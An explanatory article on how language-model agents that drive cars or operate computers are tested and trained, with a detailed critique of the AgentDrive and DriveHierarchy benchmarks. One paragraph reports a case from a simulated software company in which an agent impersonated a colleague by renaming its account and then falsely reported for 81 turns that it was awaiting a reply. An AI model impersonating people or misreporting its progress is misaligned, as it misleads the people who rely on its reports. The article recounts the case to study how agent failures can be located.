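# Evaluating and training AI agents that use language-model reasoning to control autonomous systems

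## How a reasoning agent controls a machine, and why testing it differs from testing a model

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out, and then repeats the process with new information. Agents drive cars, move robot arms and operate computers. Many newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and write out some reasoning before they act. An agent's *policy* is whatever turns its observations into its next action, and can be a trained network or a hand-written rule. A *vision-language model* (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images or video and answers in text. The text a model writes before it acts or answers is its *reasoning trace*, which papers also call chain-of-thought.

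Developers need to know whether such an agent will behave well over a whole drive or an afternoon of office work. Tests that suit a chatbot do not measure this, because the agent works in a loop.

### One cycle of the loop

A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a two-way street, and a stopped delivery van ahead is blocking most of the lane. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA describes a driving model meant for such scenes. One cycle of the model runs roughly as follows.

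Cameras supply images of the street, and the car adds a record of its own recent motion. A vision encoder converts the images into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The language model then writes a short trace that links a decision to its cause, such as "nudge left, because a stopped van blocks the lane and nothing is coming". (NVIDIA's annotators labelled the training data using a fixed list of driving decisions, which includes this "out-of-lane nudge".) Next, a smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in five or ten passes into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature. Each pair covers a tenth of a second, so together they describe a path 6.4 seconds long. A controller, which is ordinary control software, calculates the steering and braking needed to follow that path. The car moves, the cameras deliver new images in which the van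 is closer, and the cycle repeats.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert works from the language model's internal values for the images, the prompt and the written reasoning together. No program parses the sentence about the van. The path can therefore depend on the written reasoning, but the architecture does not guarantee that it does.

### Two ways to connect a language model to a machine

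Alpamayo-R1 is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a VLM extended to output actions, such as a path for a car or movements for a robot arm. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares this design with another, in which a VLM only gives guidance and separate planning software produces the motion. In the van example, the VLM might output "pass on the left, slowly", and a conventional planner would compute the path. The DriveVLM system works this way.

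The split lets a planner reject a path that the car cannot physically follow or that runs too close to the van. The planner can also update several times while the slower language model is still writing. The drawback is that a word like "slowly" must be converted into a number. A VLA avoids that conversion, but the whole large model must then finish in time for every cycle. A jointly trained system can also be harder to debug because it may be unclear which internal part caused a failure, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

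Agents that operate computers are divided in a similar way. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a model plus a *harness*, the surrounding program that selects what the model receives, executes its commands, stores state and checks results. Changing the harness alone can change an agent's score. In the SWE-agent project, a redesigned interface substantially improved results on software-repair tasks with the same model. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and harness together.

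### What a static test leaves out

In a static test, a model gets fixed questions with known answers. For example, a test might show it 1,000 street photographs, each with a question such as whether the car may pass a van on the left. A wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next, so 900 right answers mean 90% accuracy, whatever their order. When the same model drives past a single van, making ten decisions a second, most of these conditions no longer hold, and a score is harder to interpret.

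The agent's outputs now determine its later inputs. If the car drifts left at second two, the images at second three show the street from too far left, and no test author chose those images. There also isn't always one right answer, since waiting behind the van, creeping out for a better view and going round at once can each be good driving. Guan and colleagues stress that a recorded path is one driver's choice in one situation, not a universal optimum. Other road users also respond to what the car does. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a widely used driving benchmark, gives the example of overtaking, where the car has to decide whether to continue or drop back based on what the other vehicles do from moment to moment.

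Response time also matters when an agent controls a machine, whereas a model can take four seconds to interpret a photograph and still get full marks. NVIDIA measured 99 milliseconds per cycle for Alpamayo-R1, 70 of them for writing the trace, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres per cycle. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, ran the released model on a different computer and measured about four seconds for a single path. The same car would travel about 56 metres before the plan was ready, and might well have hit the van by then.

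Two runs of the same scene may end differently, because the model samples its words partly at random and the action expert starts from random numbers. One good run is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable, so some testers of software agents report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task.

When a run fails, somebody also has to find out where it went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Those 81 steps were useless, but they all resulted from something earlier. In 37 of 88 failed runs from one public collection,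 Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. The exact count should be treated with some caution because they used an AI model as annotator, but another study also found mistakes hard to locate. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in each run and then asked six leading models to find it. The best model found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

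### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Driving researchers use two kinds of test, and the difference matters for nearly every result in the field. In *open-loop evaluation*, testers score a model's answers or plans on recorded inputs, which its actions never change. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the model's actions change what it receives next, and testers score the whole run. One complete run, in a simulator or in the real world, is called a *rollout*.

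A recording of a human's drive supplies a series of observations. In an open-loop test, the model produces a plan at observation t and then receives the recorded observation t + 1, whatever the plan was. A closed-loop test computes observation t + 1 from the position the car has reached by following the model's plan.

The nuPlan benchmark includes both open-loop and closed-loop tests, and divides the closed-loop tests by how the other traffic behaves. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark in detail.

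| Test | What moves the car | What other road users do | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | The human driver's recorded path | Repeat the recording | Differences in position and heading between the planned path and the human's |
| Closed-loop, replayed traffic | The planner's output, through a controller | Repeat the recording | Collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed, safety margins, comfort |
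| Closed-loop, reacting traffic | The planner's output, through a controller | Vehicles adjust their speed to those ahead; pedestrians and cyclists repeat the recording | The same as with replayed traffic |

The controller keeps a planner from earning points with a path that no car could follow. Reacting traffic is meant to prevent simulated collisions that a real driver would have avoided. If the tested car stops behind the van where the human driver did not, a replayed car will hit it from behind.

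A small bias can affect open-loop and closed-loop results very differently. Suppose a model's plans move the car 3 centimetres towards the van in every cycle. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human driver's path before each frame, so the error never grows beyond what one plan contains. In a closed-loop test, each cycle begins where the last one ended, so after 30 cycles, or three seconds, the car is 90 centimetres off course unless the model corrects itself. An open-loop test can also underrate a model, because one that sensibly waits behind the van scores poorly if the human went round.

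*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan were negatively correlated. Among planners of that time, those that better predicted the human driver's path tended to drive worse. Closed-loop scores also need careful interpretation, because a simulator's images and traffic only approximate real ones, and the results can depend on details of the controller.

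### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its probability of success falls below one half once a task reaches 69 steps. To complete a 100-step task 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

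Real agents break the independence assumption, which can make the estimate too low or too high. It can be too low because agents sometimes recover from mistakes. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of cases after a first mistake. At that rate, success in the example rises from 37% to about 56% (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.305). Recovery depended on the task and the feedback available. Software-engineering agents often failed to notice a mistake but recovered anyway, because feedback such as error messages exposed what their reasoning had missed.

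Errors also cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. They interpret this as one error leading to another, though some of the difference could come from tasks that are hard throughout. The effect of clustering on the success rate depends on how many errors a task can tolerate. For example, 100-step runs would still average one wrong step in 100 if one run in ten had ten errors and the rest had none. If any error is fatal, 90% of these runs succeed, compared with 37% when errors are scattered. If the task tolerates up to three errors, 90% still succeed, compared with about 98% when errors are scattered.

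*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test built from chains of dependent software requests, offers a direct check of the assumption that errors are independent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it attempted them one at a time. Multiplying that rate over a chain of 20 predicts about 35% success, but the model completed 72.7%, about twice the forecast. Part of the gap probably came from the grading, which looked only at the end result and the earlier checks on which later steps depended. The rest plausibly arose because a model that handles the early segments of a given setting tends to handle the later ones. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors only as a useful null model and suggests that long runs tend to go either well or badly off course.

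### Learning from recordings and learning from consequences

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy recorded expert behaviour. Developers collect many examples of situations paired with the expert's action, then adjust the network until it gives those actions high probability. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 this way to reproduce reasoning traces as well as paths. The method has large practical advantages, since recordings of human driving are abundant and developers don't have to define good driving beyond "what the driver did". Its weakness is that the recordings contain only the situations that experts get into, and a policy driving the car gets into others. Researchers call this kind of difference between training and use *distribution shift*.

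*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much harm this can do. If a policy errs with probability e in the situations that the expert visits, and each of a task's T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²e. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) adds that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra penalty does grow with the square of T.

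One factor of T is there because a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a first mistake. The other is there because that mistake can take the agent into a situation the expert never encountered, where its training offers no guidance and, in the worst case, it errs at every remaining step. This process, in which small mistakes lead to larger ones, is called *compounding error*.

If T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, and e = 0.001, the bound is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 mistaken steps out of a possible 100. If errors did not spread, the expected number would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) helps explain the gap with a short derivation. The first error falls on step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t − 1), and an agent that stays lost from then on is wrong for T − t + 1 steps. With these numbers, summing over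 all t gives about 4.9 mistaken steps, roughly half the bound and some fifty times 0.1. Only about one run in ten contains an error, but such a run is wrong for half its steps on average.

The theorem describes a worst case and does not predict how a particular car will drive. At T = 1,000, less than two minutes on the road, the bound equals 1,000, the most any policy could lose, so it rules nothing out. Many mistakes are also easy to undo. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss grows only in proportion to T if the expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake and the policy's error rate holds in the situations the policy itself reaches. Their dataset aggregation method collects expert labels for those situations.

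*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy on scores for its own actions instead of on examples to copy. The policy acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. In the last training stage of Alpamayo-R1, for instance, the model generates several outputs for the same scene, and the algorithm favours those that score above the group's average. If the policy acts in a simulator, its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes. When the car drifts, the next image shows the van too close, and a collision lowers the score. This requires a good simulator and a good reward, since a reward for progress alone would favour squeezing past the van. RL is not always closed-loop, however. NVIDIA scored Alpamayo-R1's outputs on recorded scenes, partly by their distance from the human's path, so in that stage the model got feedback on its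 own plans but never received the images those plans would have led to.

A fixed dataset of any size cannot supply those images, because it records only one action at each moment and what followed. If every recorded driver passed the van with a metre to spare, no file shows the street from 20 centimetres away, or which steering correction would have worked from there. Developers can fill some of the gap artificially. Guan and colleagues cite ChauffeurNet, a 2019 driving model whose developers added synthetic disturbances to the recorded drives so that the training data included recoveries. But developers who do this have to guess in advance which mistakes the policy will make, and they can only find out by letting it drive.

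## AgentDrive: 300,000 generated driving scenarios and 100,000 multiple-choice questions

Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few brake failures, icy bridges or impaired drivers, and staging thousands of such events would be unsafe. Language models can easily invent them, and Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) used several models to do so in *AgentDrive*. Their benchmark has three parts: 300,000 written scenarios (AgentDrive-Gen), simulated runs of those scenarios with safety labels (AgentDrive-Sim), and 100,000 multiple-choice questions (AgentDrive-MCQ). They also tested 50 language models, but only on the questions, so the scores don't measure how well a model controls a car.

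### Writing a scenario

Each scenario starts with one choice on each of seven axes: the type of situation, driver behaviour, the environment, the road layout, the tested car's objective, the difficulty and the traffic density. One combination is a red-light dilemma with an aggressive driver at an urban intersection on a foggy night, with heavy traffic, high difficulty and the objective of avoiding a collision. The sampling method is designed to spread the choices evenly along each axis, but most of the finished scenarios take place in daytime, in clear weather and with good visibility.

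A program turns the combination into a prompt and adds numerical hints that depend on the difficulty, such as a maximum acceleration of 2.5 m/s² for easy scenarios and 6 m/s² for hard ones. The language model then writes the scenario in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The file lists the lanes, the speed limit, the traffic light, the weather, each vehicle's starting position and speed, and any timed events, such as another car braking suddenly.

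Another program compares the file with a schema, which is a list of required fields and permitted values. For instance, a run must last at least 60 steps, which is six seconds at ten steps a second. If the file breaks a rule, a repair program corrects it or tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Further checks remove duplicates.

Such checks are good at catching malformed files, but they can't establish that a scenario is realistic. The schema also requires a speed limit between 60 and 140 km/h, which excludes the 50 km/h streets where a car might well meet a stopped delivery van. It stores the road layout as a text description, and Ferrag and colleagues do not explain how a hairpin bend or a foggy night in the text changes the simulated drive.

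The runs take place in highway-env, a lightweight open-source simulator. Farama's *Behavior*, part of the simulator's documentation, describes the short formulas that control the other vehicles. These vehicles speed up or slow down based on their own speed and the gap ahead, and change lanes when this helps them without forcing the car behind to brake too hard. This simplicity makes hundreds of thousands of runs practical. The simulator's standard junction has no traffic signals, according to Farama's *Environments*, so Ferrag and colleagues presumably added their own.

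### Time-to-collision

AgentDrive's main safety measure is *time-to-collision*, the number of seconds until the tested car would hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their current speeds:

time-to-collision = (position of vehicle ahead − position of tested car) ÷ (speed of tested car − speed of vehicle ahead)

The formula applies only when the tested car is behind and moving faster. Suppose it is travelling at 30 m/s, and a car 40 metres ahead is travelling at 20 m/s. The gap is closing at 10 m/s, so the time-to-collision is 40 ÷ 10 = 4 seconds. AgentDrive takes the lowest time-to-collision in each run and counts it as "unsafe" below 0.5 seconds and as a near miss below 1.0 second. At these speeds, the cars would reach the near-miss threshold when their positions were 10 metres apart and the unsafe threshold at 5 metres.

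However, AgentDrive's printed formula omits the vehicle length that the usual formula subtracts from the distance. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022), which traces the measure to a 1972 paper by Hayward, gives the usual formula. Cars in highway-env are 5 metres long by default, according to Farama's documentation, so two cars whose positions are 5 metres apart are already touching. If the code follows the printed formula and uses cars of that length, cars closing at 10 m/s (36 km/h) or less collide before they reach the unsafe threshold.

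The thresholds are also low, although Ferrag and colleagues call them consistent with established standards. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023) found values between 1 and 3 seconds in earlier studies, but itself used 0.75 seconds for connected automated vehicles. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) used 1.5 seconds, following a model from the US highway agency. Under the 1.5-second threshold, a run with a minimum of 0.8 seconds contains a traffic conflict, but AgentDrive would not label it unsafe.

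Any threshold of this kind is only a rough guide to real crashes. In 2008 the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* compared simulated conflicts at 83 junctions with insurance claims from the same junctions. Conflict counts explained about 41% of the variation in crashes between junctions, while traffic volume alone explained about 68%. There were about 20,000 simulated conflicts for every real crash.

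### From a run to a label

Each run receives one of four labels. The printed rules amount to the following checks, in this order:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | The car crashed, crossed the stop line on red, or had a time-to-collision below 0.5 seconds |
| Safe goal | The car stopped at a red light and later crossed on green |
| Safe stop | The car stopped at a red light and did not cross on green |
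| Inefficient | Anything else |

A car that keeps to the speed limit on a motorway, overtakes a lorry with plenty of room and never has a time-to-collision below 4 seconds is labelled "inefficient". It did nothing unsafe and had no traffic light to stop at, so no other label is left. A car that arrives at a green light and drives straight through gets the same label. So does a motorway run with a minimum time-to-collision of 0.8 seconds, because the rules never use the near-miss threshold. The label also doesn't depend on the car's speed over the run or on whether it achieved the objective in its scenario file.

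The released labels may follow different rules from the printed ones. Ferrag and colleagues also label shorter segments of each run, and the most common label is "safe goal", with more than five million segments. Under the printed rules, each of these would include a stop at a red light and a crossing on green. Either traffic lights are very common in the scenarios, or the code doesn't follow the printed rules. Anyone training on the labels should first check how the released files treat runs without a traffic light, because a model might otherwise learn that smooth motorway driving is a fault.

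### Who drives the simulated car

Ferrag and colleagues never say who or what drives the simulated car. Knowing which simulator they used doesn't answer the question, because it allows several kinds of control. According to Farama's *Actions*, a program can choose among five commands, such as "faster" or "lane left", or set the throttle and steering directly, and a person can use the arrow keys.

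This gap matters because a label depends on the driver as well as the scenario. A cautious driver might get through the foggy junction while a reckless one crashes, so the share of unsafe runs does not measure how hard the scenarios are. A developer who used the runs for imitation learning would be copying a driver of unknown quality. If the labels are sound, though, they could help filter out the worst runs.

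The paper describes AgentDrive as a closed-loop evaluation of language-model agents, but it reports no driving results for any of the 50 models. In principle, a researcher could let one of them drive by connecting it to the simulator's five commands. *PlannerForge* (2026) uses generated scenarios to test and improve a specific driver, a motion planner. Its language-model agents create the scenarios, run the planner in them and adjust its cost function, the formula it uses to compare possible paths. In a test with a sample of 400, this raised the planner's success rate from 50.4% to 70.2% and cut collisions from 19.0% to 8.4%.

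### The multiple-choice test

To make the questions, a language model first describes a scenario in 10 to 12 sentences. A model then writes one question of each of five types from that description, each with four options, a correct answer and a short justification. The 100,000 questions therefore cover about 20,000 scenarios.

The table below pairs each type with an illustrative question about a car catching up with a lorry in the rain. Scores are percentages, and the last column gives the median score across all the models in the published results.

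| Type | Illustrative question | ChatGPT 4o | GPT-5 Chat | Qwen3 235B | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | How many seconds until the car reaches the lorry? | 55.0 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| Policy | How long a following gap does rain call for? | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Hybrid | What distance covers braking plus a margin for rain? | 72.5 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 32.5 |
| Scenario | What is the main hazard? | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
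| Comparative | Is it safest to brake, change lane, hold speed or accelerate? | 90.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| Overall | | 82.5 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 65.5 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is mostly of historical interest. The ranking is also not very precise. Ferrag and colleagues mention 2,000 samples, but the scores within each question type differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which fits 40 questions per type, or 200 in all. If so, ChatGPT 4o beat GPT-5 Chat by three questions, and it got all 40 policy questions right but only 22 of the 40 physics questions. That difference between policy and physics is much too large to be chance.

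Ferrag and colleagues conclude that language models lack "numerical grounding". The test's format is at least as likely to have caused much of the gap, because it limited each answer to 16 tokens. For example, if a driver travelling at 25 m/s takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the car covers 25 metres before braking and 25² ÷ (2 × 5) = 62.5 metres while braking, or 87.5 metres in total. A model that can write out those steps has a good chance of getting them right, but 16 tokens leave room for little more than the letter of an answer.

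Some of the lowest scores support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85% on policy questions but 0% on both physics and hybrid questions, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 11.5% overall. Random guessing would score about 25%. These models most likely began to explain their reasoning and reached the limit before giving an answer letter. The driving agents described earlier write a reasoning trace before they act, so a test that doesn't allow written reasoning is a poor measure of how well they calculate.

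### What the questions are good for

Generated tests let a developer hold six axes fixed and change only the weather, or ask about a thousand tyre blowouts without endangering anyone. Scoring each question type separately can also expose weaknesses that an average would hide. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, matched ChatGPT 4o on physics but scored 27.5% on policy, which is close to guessing. If a model chooses a dangerous manoeuvre when it has a clear description and no time pressure, its developers get an inexpensive warning before they try it in a car.

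The answer key is a weaker point. The automatic checks confirm that a question has four distinct options, no more than 25 words and, where the type requires it, numbers. Ferrag and colleagues also mention a cross-check for correctness but do not explain how it works, and they report no human review. Some answers counted as physics errors could therefore be due to mistakes in the key. *DriveCombo* (2026) also used a language model to write driving questions, but had human experts help verify the options.

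Models may also have an advantage on questions generated by related models. GPT-4o was used to generate some of the questions, and ChatGPT 4o scored highest. But Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were also used, and the versions of them in the test all scored below 70%, so any such advantage was not general.

Using text instead of images limits the results more seriously. In real fog, the hard part is noticing the lorry, but an AgentDrive description states that it is there. Like other static tests, this one also leaves out response time and the effects of earlier mistakes. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a model knows traffic rules and can pick a sensible action from a list when someone else has described the scene, but not that it would see the hazard, respond in time or recover from its own mistake.

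Earlier work that Ferrag and colleagues review suggests that this distinction matters in practice. Pei and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 700 driving-theory questions and 54 hazard-perception videos, in the format of a real licensing exam. GPT-4 did well on the theory, but no model passed the hazard-perception part. The exam did not require the models to drive. *DrivingBench* (2026) let general-purpose models steer a real Toyota Corolla, and *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested the same models on both questions and simulated driving.

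## DriveHierarchy: the same models answering questions and driving

*DriveHierarchy*, published in September 2026, examines whether models that answer driving questions well also drive well. It tests the same 15 vision-language models on 14,000 questions and in 100 simulated driving scenarios. Thirteen of the models are general-purpose, and two had extra training on driving data. All have openly available weights, and they range from 2 to 78 billion parameters.

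### Four ranks, from seeing to driving

The benchmark sorts driving ability into four "ranks". The first three consist of questions about recorded images from public driving datasets, and the fourth is driving itself.

| Rank | Kinds of task | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 8 | How many metres away is the nearest vehicle in the front camera? | 17.77 |
| Memory across views and time | 4 | How many different vehicles does the front camera show over five seconds? | 7 |
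| Reasoning about what happens next | 2 | Will the black car behind drift right, slow down gently, reverse or accelerate? | Slow down gently |
| Driving | 10 | The vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | Slow down in time, then continue |

Each answer earns between 0 and 100 points. Multiple-choice answers are marked right or wrong, but numerical answers can earn partial credit. For example, a distance that is off by a factor of two gets about half the points. The overall question score is weighted 30% for perception, 30% for memory and 40% for reasoning.

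In one of the two reasoning tasks, the model must put a set of images in the order they were taken. The score is the percentage of image pairs in the right order, so a random order scores 50 on average. All 15 models scored between 44 and 50.3, so none showed any real ability to do the task. The task still makes up about a sixth of the overall question score.

### The driving score

In the driving test, the model receives a front-camera image, an overhead view of the route and a short text. The text gives the car's speed, the next navigation instruction, the remaining distance and the coordinates of upcoming points on the route. The model must reply with only a steering value between −1 and 1 and a target speed. A small program turns the target speed into throttle or braking. The run ends when the car arrives, collides, stays off the road for more than 1.5 seconds, gets stuck or runs out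 of time.

The score for a run is a product:

driving score = route × safety × efficiency

The route term is the percentage of the route completed. The safety term starts at 1, and each violation multiplies it by a penalty: 0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.2 for another vehicle, 0.3 for a fixed object and 0.7 for running out of time. Time spent off the route lowers it further. The efficiency term also has a maximum of 1 and falls if the car takes a detour or drives slowly.

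A car that drives half its route perfectly and then hits another vehicle scores 50 × 0.2 × 1 = 10. Averaging the three terms on a 100-point scale would give the same run (50 + 20 + 100) ÷ 3, or about 57. Multiplication stops good progress from making up for a crash, but it also gives weak drivers similar scores near zero. For example, a car that hits another vehicle after 5% of the route scores 1. Efficiency has little effect on such low scores, because a run that ends early is neither long nor slow.

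### What the models scored

All scores in this table are out of 100. The last ten columns give the average for each family of scenarios.

| Model | Questions | Driving | Pedestrians | Obstacles | Turning | Junction | T-junction | Disturbed traffic | Sudden braking | Merging | Yielding | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.5 | 12.62 | 28.0 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 16.6 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 43.9 | 3.0 | 9.4 | 4.1 |
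| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 54.5 | 9.37 | 21.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 9.3 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 9B | 45.5 | 5.40 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| ReasonDrive 7B | 43.1 | 4.20 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 22.4 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 49.6 | 3.45 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3 78B | 46.9 | 3.14 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
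| InternVL3.5 2B | 39.3 | 1.22 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 46.6 | 1.11 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 45.1 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| ZwZ 8B | 45.1 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.3 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
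| Pixtral 12B | 42.3 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 43.5 | 0.70 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 43.9 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DA-DriveLM 4B | 38.3 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Question scores run from 38 to 54, while nine of the models averaged about 1.2 or less at driving, which is very poor. The size of the gap means little, because guessing on a yes/no question earns about 50 and a car that never moves earns 0. A more informative comparison is whether the models that do better on questions also drive better. Each model drove each scenario once, so the order of models with nearly equal driving scores is not reliable.

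### How closely the two go together

A rank correlation between two orderings of the same models is 1 if the orderings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. *DriveHierarchy* reports that the models' driving ranks correlate at 0.66 with their perception ranks, 0.60 with their memory ranks and 0.42 with their reasoning ranks, and takes this as a sign that perception and scene integration are the main bottlenecks.

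Fifteen models are too few to support that ordering. A standard way to get a 95% interval for a correlation r is to convert it to ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), and convert back. For reasoning, with r = 0.42 and n = 15, the converted value is about 0.45 and the margin is 0.57, so the interval runs from roughly −0.12 to 0.77. The interval for perception runs from 0.23 to 0.88. Reasoning could therefore matter as much as perception or not at all. The uncertainty is probably even larger, since several models come from the same family and are not independent.

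The correlations also depend on which tasks are in each rank. Reasoning has only two, and one of them is the image-ordering task that no model could do. Perception includes a task in which the model draws a box around a described object. Thirteen models scored below 6 on it, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 67 and ReasonDrive, which is built on a smaller Qwen2.5-VL, scored 63. Most of the others probably gave coordinates on a different scale from the pixels the question asked for. Without this task, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.51 for perception, not far from the figure for reasoning.

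ReasonDrive was the best at predicting what other road users would do, scoring 78.9 against 62.6 for the next model. But it came fourth at driving, with 4.2 points out of 100, and more than half of that total came from the sudden-braking scenarios. It was also the worst of the 15 models at estimating the distance to the nearest object, while the three models that drove best were the three best at that task.

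ReasonDrive's lead in prediction may come partly from its training. Chahe and Zhou (2025) fine-tuned their models on 5,280 question-answer pairs from DriveLM, one of the datasets *DriveHierarchy* draws its questions from. But familiarity with DriveLM can't fully explain the lead, because DA-DriveLM, which was adapted to the same dataset, came last in both prediction and driving.

### Training on questions

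*DriveHierarchy* tests more directly whether getting better at answering questions makes a model drive better, which a correlation can't show. It trains Qwen3-VL 8B on the kinds of question where that model lagged furthest behind the best one. The training included none of the driving scenarios.

| Questions used in training | Driving score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Distances and boxes around objects | 4.94 |
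| Counting across cameras and relative positions | 5.17 |
| Predicting what others will do | 4.60 |
| All of these | 8.02 |

Driving improved every time, and the last version would have come third in the main table. This is better evidence of a link than the correlations, but it is less clear what the model learned. Three different sets of questions produced nearly the same gain, which would make sense if they all mainly taught the model to give short, well-formed answers. After training on the first set, the model's boxes still scored about 1, yet its driving score rose fivefold. Training on unrelated short-answer questions would have helped test this explanation, but the study did not do this. It also covers only one base model, with one run per scenario.

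Research on robots gives another reason for caution. *VLM4VLA* (2026) trained vision-language models on seven kinds of auxiliary task, including questions about physical scenes, before training them to control robots. Improvement on those tasks did not guarantee better control. Adding control-related training to the vision encoder consistently improved control, but *DriveHierarchy* left the encoder unchanged.

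### Were the controls the problem?

General-purpose models have probably had little training in turning an image into a steering value, so low driving scores might reflect unfamiliar controls more than poor judgement. The results by scenario give this explanation some support. The best scores came from sudden braking, which mostly requires controlling speed. No model averaged more than 1 in the turning scenarios, which depend on steering.

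The models also had to convert route coordinates into a steering value without writing out any steps, a handicap similar to the 16-token limit in AgentDrive. The program limits how fast the steering can change, so going from straight ahead to full lock takes about two seconds. *DriveHierarchy* reports no score for a competent driver using the same controls, which would have shown how much the controls lower scores.

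*BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested four driving models that produce text, using a second language model to translate the text into controls, either as free numbers or as choices from a fixed list. Over 220 simulated routes, the average driving score was about 38 with free numbers and 39 with the list. No combination of driving model and format completed more than 13% of routes without a violation. The format made little difference, although mistakes by the translating model could have lowered both scores.

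Training on driving seems to matter much more. SimLingo is built on a language model with one billion parameters, according to *Language2Drive* (2026), which makes it smaller than any model in the table. It outputs points along a path for a controller to follow. Hu and colleagues list its driving score on Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark with milder penalties, as 85.94. So a small model can drive well in simulation, but SimLingo had both different controls and specialised training, and we can't tell from its score how much each contributed.

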